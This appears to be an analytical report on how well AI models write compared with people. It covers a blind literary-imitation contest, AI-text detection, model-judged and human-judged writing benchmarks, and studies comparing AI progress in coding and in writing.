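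The instructions contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, which the writer had to turn back into prose. Three writers worked on each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, were given the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author.

For the second half of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained that author's model to reproduce the passage from its summary. They left the contest passages out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model then wrote one passage, which competed with all three human versions.

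The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the US and Britain judged the pairs, but no writer judged their own work. Each judge chose the better-written passage and explained why. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

### What the odds ratios mean

The results come as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, in this case the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one. If *p* is the AI's win rate, then

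$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Because one passage wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI's odds, and it looks more dramatic than the win rate. An odds ratio of 1.87 seems to mean that readers chose the AI nearly twice as often as the human. But the AI's odds are only √1.87, or about 1.37, so it won 58% of the time. These are the results for writing quality:

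| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | AI's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock models | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% |
| Stock models | General | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned models | General | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers chose professional writers over the stock models nearly three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose. Trained readers' preference was modest (confidence interval 52% to 64%), but it was stronger for style, where they chose the fine-tuned model 74% of the time.

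The 27% averages models with very different results. Trained readers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passages 43% of the time, which is close enough to half that the model and the professional writers may have been equal. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the rise from 19% to 58% is the fairest measure of the training's effect. If the formula for blind pairwise comparison holds, the same readers would choose a fine-tuned GPT-4o passage over one from the unmodified model about 85% of the time. This is approximate, because the fine-tuned models imitated only 30 of the 50 authors.

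The training was also cheap. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, whereas the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. However, the $81 covers only the raw text, not the work of planning a book, steering the model through it and editing the result.

### How far readers agreed

The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

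$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 if readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. When judging quality, trained readers had a kappa of 0.41 on the stock models' pairs and 0.67 on the fine-tuned models' pairs. If two readers would agree half the time by chance, those kappas correspond to about 70% and 84% agreement. General readers had kappas of 0.08 and 0.12, or about 54% and 56% agreement.

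General readers chose the fine-tuned models 70% of the time, so they were not simply guessing, which would have produced an even split. They shared a preference, though individual tastes varied a great deal. That preference matters to a publisher selling to thousands of people, but one general reader's judgment of one passage is very weak evidence of what readers in general prefer.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same contest, trained readers preferred the human passage to the stock models' in 82.7% of pairs, a more lopsided result. That paper counts the majority verdict of three readers on each pair. If each of three readers independently chose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority would choose it 82% of the time.

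### Why readers chose as they did

General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and quoted lines to show how a passage built a character or a voice. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. A reader like that may rate a passage lower because it imitates the author's style well.

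The passages in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte show what fine-tuning changed. In the scene, a man named Kant comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows and feels let down by the mild response. Stock GPT-4o compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by explaining the scene's point. All three trained readers preferred the plainer human version. The fine-tuned model described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button", in narration that sounded like Kant, and all three preferred its version to the same human passage. A general reader found it hard to follow and preferred the human one.

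Even so, when readers of both kinds compared the fine-tuned model's lively passage with Tulathimutte's original, they judged it closer in style than the human imitations only 18% of the time, the lowest figure by far among the 30 authors.

The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred passages AI had written. One had expected to be able to tell and was "pretty horrified". Another went back to their own work to look for something that a model couldn't mimic. Several decided that the value of writing lies more in the process and intention behind it than in how well the sentences read.

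Two of the comments bear on the results. One writer worried that they had judged mainly by readability, and so had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said they had treated the assignments partly as paid work, done in limited time. If others did the same, the models were compared with competent work rather than the writers' best.

### Whether a machine can recognise the prose

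Fine-tuning removed the habits that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, looked for in 2025. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the stock models' passages, only 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages, and no human passages. Another, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the stock models' passages and none of the fine-tuned models'.

One of those habits was using clichés. Passages with more clichés got higher detector scores, and trained readers tended to reject passages with high scores. But cliché density accounted for only about 16% of that link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. So most of what trained readers disliked was something a cliché count misses, such as the over-explanation in the scene about Kant.

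Stock models still have recognisable writing habits in late 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested how well AI writing can be detected in about 36,000 documents, including fiction, news and student essays (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). The newest version of Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

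Models could even identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. This would be hard if all language models wrote badly in the same way, so the result suggests that each company's training affects the prose differently. Texts from other companies' models were much harder to identify. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was usually mistaken for Claude.

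A recognisable style isn't necessarily bad, however. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of each of the 15 stories by writers with more than a million ratings on Goodreads, a site for book reviews. Detection shows that stock models have not learned to write like people in general, but it doesn't measure whether readers would enjoy the result.

### What the contest leaves out

The contest tested only prose style, because the summaries supplied the characters, the events and their order, which an author normally has to invent. The models also competed against graduate students' imitations of authors such as Kazuo Ishiguro, rather than the authors' own work, which readers might have recognised. Beating those imitations doesn't show that a model can write as well as the authors themselves.

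The human writers were aged 25 to 35. Several have since won fellowships or sold books to major publishers, so they represent strong early-career writers rather than established novelists.

The fine-tuned models also had some advantages. Each trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received only 20 samples, though they may have read more on their own. The researchers regenerated any passage that copied the author's words or left out part of the summary. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing in the models' passages but not in the writers'. At a win rate of 58%, even a small advantage could matter.

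On the other hand, the contest may understate what current models can do, because all three stock models were about two years old by late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated it with current models. The closest comparison is a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, which *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites as support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to the 57% among the contest's general readers, but the quiz takers chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample.

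A model trained on one author's work can imitate that author in short literary passages at least as well as a promising young writer can. Trained readers judged stock models from 2024 to be worse than those writers, while the general public judged them to be slightly better.

### Original and longer fiction

There is much less evidence about stories that a model invents itself, or about anything as long as a novel. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling assistant developed with writers, reports that in earlier research people found unaided AI fiction inferior to human writing. Writers' complaints include repetition, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. The paper also reports that models appear more skilled with each release.

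Length brings other problems. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) aimed to compare AI novels with real ones, but it had GPT-5 write opening chapters of about 5,000 words instead of whole books. The researchers chose the shorter length partly because of the cost and partly because they expected the text to be more coherent. The study didn't test whether GPT-5 could finish a novel, but this choice suggests that researchers who would have liked complete novels did not trust a 2025 model to produce them.

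Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, reports that in some stories by leading models, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A model has few chances to make such a mistake in a 450-word passage but thousands in a novel. Models are probably still much worse than professionals at writing whole novels, but nobody has tested this with a blind comparison.

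### A textbook author's experience

Lambert's account in Interconnects of writing a textbook is the most detailed evidence on long explanatory non-fiction. The models were excellent at some tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro found obscure typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages. Lambert also had to keep two versions of the book consistent, one online and one with the publisher, and thinks this would have taken five times as long without AI agents.

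Claude was the better editor. Lambert had it go through the publisher's comments one at a time, show the text around each and note whether the fix was simple. Lambert then wrote the correction or asked for suggestions. Some of Claude's phrases ended up in the book, and he found its ideas helpful when he was stuck.

In all these tasks, the model makes or proposes a small change to an existing text. Models did badly at writing a chapter from scratch. Lambert calls them "genuinely horrible at long-form technical writing", and says their prose gets cute where the subject doesn't need it. He expects larger models to make fewer small errors, because they can hold more knowledge, but doesn't expect them to become much better at using it. He thinks the hardest part comes early, when an author decides how to organise a subject. He also thinks that in two to five years people will still do most of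 the work on the best textbooks.

This is one person's testimony, and Lambert knew which sentences came from a model. He also enjoys writing and has a rule against using AI text in his essays. But he is an expert on both the subject and the models, was in a hurry to finish, and was willing to keep AI sentences he loved.

The models might have done better if he had worked with them differently, though he doubts that the more elaborate methods he suggests would make a dramatic difference. So the models of 2026 seem to be useful to a professional writer of long non-fiction but can't replace one well. A blind test in which teachers compared AI chapters with published ones would be better evidence and fairly easy to run.

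### Stories that models grade

These studies don't measure how fast models' prose is improving, because each covers only one point in time. Several benchmarks track successive models, but most rely on models to judge the writing.

One of the best-known writing benchmarks has each model write 500 short stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story must include ten assigned elements, such as a particular character, object, setting and tone. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, seven model judges originally scored each story from 0 to 10, using 16 questions about its plot, characters, originality and use of the elements. The last such scores that Epoch AI records are from August 2025 and cover 50 models.

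The benchmark has since switched to having models compare stories in pairs, and its ratings now show only how models rank and how far apart they are. Suppose three models have true strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Centred on zero, their ratings are −1, 0 and +1. Adding a model with a strength of 6 raises the average strength to 3, and the ratings become −2, −1, 0 and +3. The best of the original models has dropped from +1 to 0, though its stories are the same. Epoch AI stopped updating its page because it needs scores on a fixed scale to track progress.

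Pairwise ratings can still show that a new model beats an old one if both are in the same pool. In the example, the difference between the original models' ratings stays the same. The judges are a more serious problem, because they are much better at checking whether a story follows its instructions than at assessing its quality. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model judge and human reviewers compared the same 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which text followed the instructions better in 63% of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40%. Ties were allowed, so chance agreement would be below 50%, but the kappa for quality, which corrects for chance, was still only 0.08.

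Some of the weakness may come from post-training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two families of models through each stage of their training. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable, but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when they acted as judges. However, when asked which of two stories was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic check that both base models passed. Developers who use such judges to pick the more creative story may therefore not be measuring creativity.

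A rising score on the story benchmark is therefore decent evidence that models are getting better at fitting ten required elements into a short story, but weak evidence that the stories are better to read.

### Is prose getting worse?

In November 2026, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, invited applications from people who want to build models that write better. In his description, quoted in *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026), Jared Friedman says that as models have improved at coding and mathematics, "they've actually gotten worse at writing". He says that current models sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025, and that the rewards that make models good at code flatten their style.

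The description gives no data. Fogarty reports one measurement, by a firm called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that newer versions used "I'd" far more often. This shows that a model's manner can change quickly, and the change may well annoy people, but a count of one word can't show that the writing got worse. The explanation is also doubtful, because the small Olmo models that went straight to reinforcement learning on tasks such as code and mathematics kept most of their variety.

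Blind comparisons by people point the other way. For Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and copyeditors, choose between two models' responses to the same request. The requests range from bedtime stories and emails to landlords to poems in the style of the 1950s Beats. These are some of the ratings as they stood in August 2026:

| Company | Earlier model | Rating | Later model | Rating |
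|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1015 | Claude Fable 5 | 1118 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 955 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1061 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 1054 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1069 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 885 | Kimi K3 | 1066 |

If the ratings use the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.5 about 64% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.2 about 65% of the time. Under the bell-curve model of quality, each win rate corresponds to a gain of roughly half a standard deviation in under a year. Disagreement between the judges probably makes the measured gains smaller than the true ones.

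Progress was uneven. Google's gain is small enough to be noise, and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had almost the same rating. The figure for Kimi K2 is surprising, given its reputation for good writing. Either that reputation was exaggerated or the judges valued different qualities than the model's admirers did.

These ratings don't entirely refute the claim of decline. The list includes no models from 2024, and it leaves out GPT-4.5, whose prose users preferred to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 came 30th out of 35, which fits Altman's admission that OpenAI had neglected the model's writing. OpenAI's models may have got worse between early 2025 and the start of 2026 and then recovered. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that human judges matter. Still, these ratings are the best evidence available on the recent trend, and they show that professional writers prefer newer models.

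The ratings also help explain why model-judged benchmarks can mislead. Surge AI compared its human judges with EQ-Bench, a popular writing benchmark that uses a Claude model as its judge, and found that the two agreed as little as 43% of the time. One request was for a story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The human judges unanimously preferred a simple version, while EQ-Bench's judge strongly preferred one with four metaphors in its first five sentences, including time moving like "a hound circling a tree".

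The ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how close any model is to a professional. Combining them with the contest gives a very rough estimate. Trained readers in the contest chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the human writers 43% of the time. If the pairwise formula holds, a newer stock model would need to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 57% of the time to match those writers. Given how much models have improved since Opus 4.5 alone, some stock models of 2026 have probably matched them on short imitations, but only a repeat of the contest could confirm it.

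The models look strongest at routine writing. Surge AI's judges found GPT-5.2 excellent at emails and marketing copy, even though it struggled with creative work. Other models could still misjudge a simple request. When one was asked for a short speech thanking a child's school with coffee, the speech included the hope that the drink would "warm your fingers the way your kindness warmed our hearts". The fall in freelance writing jobs shows that buyers find much of this work good enough. It is less certain that the work matches a good copywriter's, since none of these studies compared the two.

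### What the fine-tuning result favours

For short passages, the contest supports the view that developers' choices hold back models' prose. The researchers only trained GPT-4o to imitate good books, without an automatic test of quality, a preference model or a model judge, and its win rate among trained readers rose from 19% to 58%. Prose was as hard to check as before, so that difficulty can't be why GPT-4o's passages had been so far behind.

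The training also seems to have redirected an ability GPT-4o already had, more than it taught a new one. The authors' complete works ranged from about 0.9 million to 10.9 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), yet models trained on more text did no better. If GPT-4o had been learning to write from these books, more text should have helped. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some authors are harder to imitate than others, and the researchers trained the models on most authors' books three times but used the books of four authors with a lot of material only once.

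Karpathy's view is consistent with part of this result, because it allows for a model learning by imitation until it is about as good as its examples. The fine-tuned models copied an acclaimed author and narrowly beat other imitators of that author. A developer who wants a model to write better than its examples, or in a good voice of its own, still needs a way to recognise success.

The contest also counts against the idea that writing seems to lag only because of what the market notices. In blind tests with nothing for sale, trained readers found stock models' prose much worse than the writers'. But the idea gets some support from general readers, who already slightly preferred the stock models' prose in 2024, and from Surge AI's ratings, which rose while people were complaining of decline.

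The contest doesn't show whether models do worse at long work because it has been neglected or because it is harder. Training on passages of 250 to 650 words teaches a model how an author's sentences sound, but not how to plan a book. Lambert's chapters failed mainly because they were poorly organised, and cheap fine-tuning has not yet been shown to fix that.

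## Coding and writing judged on the same scale

METR's time horizons and the blind contest on literary style measure such different things that they can't show which skill is further ahead. Two large studies avoided this problem by using the same method for every field, with people grading AI work in their own occupations. Neither found that models were clearly better at computer work than at writing and editing. However, both tested everyday work rather than outstanding work, and they provide little evidence of how fast each field was improving.

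### Sixty thousand ratings of everyday work

The larger study is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the research group MIT FutureTech. They started with the US Department of Labor's list of 18,786 occupational tasks and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least a tenth of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words. One assignment was to prepare three itemised restaurant bills after the till had broken down, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol.

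The published results cover 12,078 assignments based on 6,648 tasks. Each assignment was answered by five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers. They threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because some raters failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves.

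A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Of the 60,845 ratings, 60.0% were 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher, and 27.0% were 9.

Mertens and colleagues also give results for 22 groups of occupations, which they call job families. These are some of them:

| Job family | Ratings | Usable without edits | Average task length |
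|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Educational instruction and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |

Arts and media, the family that includes writers and editors, came out 1.8 percentage points ahead of computer and mathematical work. If all the ratings were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

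$$\sqrt{\frac{0.556 \times 0.444}{5755} + \frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{3955}} \approx 0.010$$

or one percentage point, which gives a margin of error of about two points. But the ratings aren't independent, because each person rated five answers to the same assignment, and a strict rater will mark down all five. If the five ratings have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is larger by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 1.34, and the margin of error is about 2.7 points. The true difference could then be anything from a lead of 0.9 points for computer work to a lead of 4.5 points for arts and media.

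The difference is therefore within sampling error. The computer tasks were also longer, and models did slightly worse on longer tasks, which could account for about 1 of the 1.8 points. The result makes a large lead for computer work unlikely, at least for the kind of work in the survey and at this standard of quality, but it doesn't show that models are better at writing than at coding.

Legal work and office support both mostly involve documents, yet their success rates are 14 points apart. A document's subject and difficulty may matter more than whether it is written in prose.

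### Newer models against older ones

Coding and writing could have equal success rates even if coding had improved faster, because coding could have started behind and caught up. Mertens and colleagues come close to testing this in an appendix, where they compare models released in 2025 with earlier ones in each job family, using only tasks that both groups attempted. They found that all but a few families improved by a similar amount.

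This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether AI is improving faster at coding than at writing. It is evidence against a very large gap in the rates of improvement, but it could easily miss a moderate one. Across all fields, the newer models' answers were usable about nine percentage points more often than the older models'. If half of the ratings in each family were for newer models, the standard error for the difference between two families' gains would be twice the one calculated above, or about two points, with a margin of error of four. If computer work had gained 11 points and arts and media only seven, coding would have been improving more than one and a half times as fast as writing, but the difference would barely stand out from chance.

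The comparison also misses much of the recent progress in coding. The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025, before METR's time horizons grew from a few hours to more than a day.

### What the survey may hide

The names of the job families are misleading, because "computer and mathematical" work includes much more than coding. In one assignment, which tested explanatory writing, a network administrator had to plan a training session for 25 staff who were moving to a new login system. One model's poor answer repeated the requirements as headings with little under them, while a better answer gave specific steps, a timetable and help for a visually impaired colleague. The arts and media family is also mixed, since it includes designers, musicians and sports coaches as well as authors.

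The format also removed much of what makes coding models useful. The models had no files to work on and couldn't run a program, read the error message and try again. The researchers told them to write no more than 700 words, which rules out most software projects. The limit rarely seemed to constrain the answers, since 84% were under 600 words, but GPT-5 had already screened the assignments to make sure a model could complete them in text alone.

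These restrictions hide weaknesses in writing too. Lambert's complaint about the textbook was that models lose control of a chapter's organisation, and a 700-word piece is too short to show much of that. But the restrictions probably hold coding back more. Keeping a memo short limits a model very little, whereas a model that can't run tests loses its main way of finding its own mistakes.

Rating errors would also make fields look more alike. Suppose raters correctly judge whether an answer is usable 75% of the time. If the true success rates in two fields are 70% and 50%, the measured rates will be 60% and 50%, half the true gap. Some of the raters had only six months' experience, and the general readers in the literary contest liked stock models' prose much more than trained readers did. More experienced raters might have separated the fields more clearly.

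### Comparing models with experienced professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval sets a higher standard, because graders compare each model's work with a professional's. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations. They wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Many require the model to read files, such as spreadsheets or photographs, and produce a finished document, such as a slide presentation.

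Another expert in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's, both unlabelled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Graders might still have recognised some models by their style, such as the dashes in OpenAI models' work, and Grok's work occasionally included the model's name.

In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Nair (2025), in *ChatGPT creators just revealed the 44 jobs most at risk*, lists a score for every occupation, including these:

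| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Editors | 75% |
| Software developers | 70% |
| Journalists | 53% |
| Lawyers | 46% |
| Producers and directors | 31% |
| Film and video editors | 17% |

Sherwood News' *How well can top AI models do these jobs?* gives the same figure for software developers, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* also reports that Claude matched or outpaced both developers and editors. But Nair's list gives audio and video technicians 30%, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* gives them 2%. At least one of these must be wrong, so the exact figure for editors may also be unreliable.

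Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that AI is better at editing than at coding. OpenAI based them on only five tasks per occupation and compared each model's work nine times on every task. A model that went from always losing one task to always winning it would gain 20 points. The five-point gap between editors and developers is therefore too small to mean anything, and the 17-point gap between developers and journalists could easily come from the choice of tasks.

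Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports wins alone separately from wins plus ties. Gizmodo describes the occupation scores as including ties, so Claude's 53% score for journalists means that the human journalist won 47% of the comparisons. If more than 6% of the comparisons were ties, the human won more often than Claude did.

Claude did surprisingly well at editors' work, given how rarely trained readers in the literary contest chose stock models' prose. The models in that contest were older, but the work was also very different. Editors often start with somebody else's text, and Lambert found models excellent at working with existing text. GDPval's 44 occupations don't include novelist, poet or technical writer, so the benchmark doesn't test the writing people complain about most.

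In the MIT study, editors, journalists, producers and film editors all belong to the arts and media family. Claude's scores for these four occupations range from 17% to 75%, so an average for the whole family is a poor measure of writing ability.

### Why plain text scored lowest

GDPval's results by file type seem to show a serious weakness in writing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 scored 14% on plain-text work, compared with 46% on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slide presentations. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on spreadsheets.

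The Decoder suggests that graders favor attractive layout even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. This fits Claude, whose strength was formatting, better than GPT-5, which had formatting as one of its main weaknesses. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Yet GPT-5 also did worse with plain text than with spreadsheets, so layout probably isn't the whole explanation.

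Another possibility is that the plain-text tasks were harder or came from fields where models are weak. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that these tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. There also can't have been many of them. Claude scored 50% at most in any format and 47.6% overall. If *x* is the share of plain-text tasks, then

$$0.14x + 0.50(1-x) \ge 0.476$$

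which means that *x* is no more than about 7%, or some 15 of the 220 tasks. The calculation is approximate, since it treats every task as having one format, but it shows that a few unusual assignments could have produced much of the low score.

Plain text is also a poor proxy for writing. A report saved as a PDF is also writing, and a customer-service reply in plain text may depend mainly on knowing the company's rules. Claude scored 75% on editors' work, which would be very unlikely if most of that work had been plain text with a 14% success rate. The low plain-text score is a reason to test plain prose separately, using the same assignments in different formats. If graders preferred the same words in a well-designed PDF, that would support The Decoder's explanation.

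### What later results add

An updated summary of *GDPval* for a 2026 conference reports that the best model matched or beat professionals about 74% of the time, up from 47.6% in the first release. It gives no breakdown by occupation, so it doesn't show whether AI improved faster at software developers' work or at editors' work.

Faster progress in coding than in editing would be hard to see on this benchmark, because Claude started at 75% for editors and 70% for developers, which left at most 25 and 30 points to gain. A later model might become far better than the average developer and still gain only a few points more in coding than in editing. The average across occupations rose by 26 points, and much of that must have come from occupations where models started lower.

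OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that an experimental version of GPT-5 scored higher on GDPval after the company trained it further to see whether its score would improve. This supports the idea that models get better at everyday office work when developers train for it, even though no simple program can grade most of that work. OpenAI doesn't say how large the improvement was or in which occupations it occurred.

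Automatic grading makes it cheaper to test new models, but it is less reliable than human grading for comparing coding with other work. OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. The grader can also run only Python programs, so OpenAI excluded three of the five public software developer tasks from automatic grading, according to the first version of *GDPval* (2025).

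The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, called GDPval-AA. In September 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the company's coding index but scored about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual chess scale, that gap means Astra would lose to the older model about 56% of the time. A model can therefore lead in coding and still be worse than its predecessor at general office work. The lower score could reflect OpenAI's priorities, but Astra also took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too soon.

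Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has reached 1866 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. The company sets its scale by giving a DeepSeek model a rating of 1600, so Opus 5.5 would beat that model about 82% of the time. The ratings don't show how often Opus 5.5 would beat a professional.

### When both are good enough

How well a model scores can depend heavily on the standard graders apply. GPT-5 fell short of the professional in about 61% of GDPval comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of the losing work, and the most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. The experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If the sample was typical, about 18% of GPT-5's work was unfit to use (0.61 × 0.29), although only 39% was at least as good as the professional's.

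Two fields could therefore have the same share of usable work and very different shares of excellent work. In the threshold model, suppose 57% of an AI's programs and 57% of its essays are good enough to use, but the quality of the programs varies twice as much from one attempt to the next. If the threshold for excellent work is two standard deviations of the programs' quality above the threshold for usable work, about one program in 29 would meet it, compared with one essay in 15,000.

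Those spreads are invented, but there is some reason to think that prose varies less in quality. Post-training reduces the variety of the stories a model writes, and a model that always writes similar, competent stories will rarely write a brilliant one. Stories can differ in meaning or style without differing in quality, though, so this is only a possibility.

Mertens and colleagues' survey offers some inconclusive evidence about higher standards. The share of answers scoring 9 rose by about nine percentage points with newer models, roughly as much as the share of usable answers, so progress across all fields wasn't limited to mediocre work. But a 9 only means that the work is better than an average worker's. A competent press release and a brilliant short story could both get a 9, as could a tidy script and an ingenious algorithm. Programmers could therefore be getting exceptional work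 from a model while novelists get none, even if coding and writing receive equal scores.

Picking the best of several attempts helps a lot with testable code but did little for GDPval's mixed office tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had a GPT-5 judge choose among four of GPT-5's attempts and gave the model detailed instructions for checking its own work. Together, these changes raised its win rate by only about five percentage points. A perfect judge would probably have raised it much more, because four independent attempts, each with a 39% chance of success, would include at least one success 86% of the time.

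## Whether progress in coding predicts progress elsewhere

People who are good at one skill tend to be good at similar ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that AI doesn't follow this pattern, because a model can do excellent work on one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to a person. Forecasters who use coding to predict how fast models will improve in other fields are making an even bolder inference, because the work in those fields may be quite unlike coding.

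### What the inference needs

Forecasters can use progress in coding to predict progress in another field if the two fields improve for the same reason, the relation between them stays the same over time, and progress in both can be expressed in the same units.

Larger networks and more computing power could plausibly drive progress in both coding and other fields, since they help a model predict every kind of text. Training against automatic tests is less likely to be a shared cause. If this training produced most of coding's recent gains, there is little reason to expect the same gains in a field that has no such tests.

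Progress in two fields may come at different times even when it has the same cause. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of speech recognition and reading comprehension, which both improved because of better neural networks. In 2013, a chart of speech-recognition scores might have helped someone estimate the scores for 2015, but it would not have shown that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018, models were beating people on a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks, so even a correct forecast of the score would have misled people about the practical effects.

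Even within a single field, the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. That upgrade added more minutes than all previous AI progress combined, but only 1.3 doublings. A forecaster who expects law or fiction to "improve as much as coding" therefore has to specify a scale. The essay argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale.

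### Nine benchmarks on one measure

METR made the most direct attempt to compare fields in July 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* took nine existing benchmarks and estimated time horizons from published scores, without running new tests. If *h* is a model's time horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *c* is the chance of guessing the answer, the model's chance of success is

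$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta \log_2(h/t)\big)$$

where β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a benchmark published separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR could estimate both *h* and β. When it published only an overall score, METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average for its own software tasks.

The estimated time horizon depends on the value assumed for β. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person ten minutes, guessing is impossible and a model scores 77%. The log-odds of success are then 1.2. If β is 0.6, the time horizon is two doublings above ten minutes, or 40 minutes. If β is really 0.3, it is four doublings above, or 160 minutes. METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it already knew the time horizons, and the estimates were within a factor of two.

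In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. METR's software trend, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024, was therefore not unusual among these subjects.

Models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. Poor tools may have been part of the problem, since 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Time horizons in self-driving grew far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

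A field can be far behind software in level but only a short time behind it. If computer use is 50 times behind, it needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach software's current level. At four months per doubling, that takes 22.6 months, or just under two years. Software will also have improved by then, so computer use would stay about two years behind.

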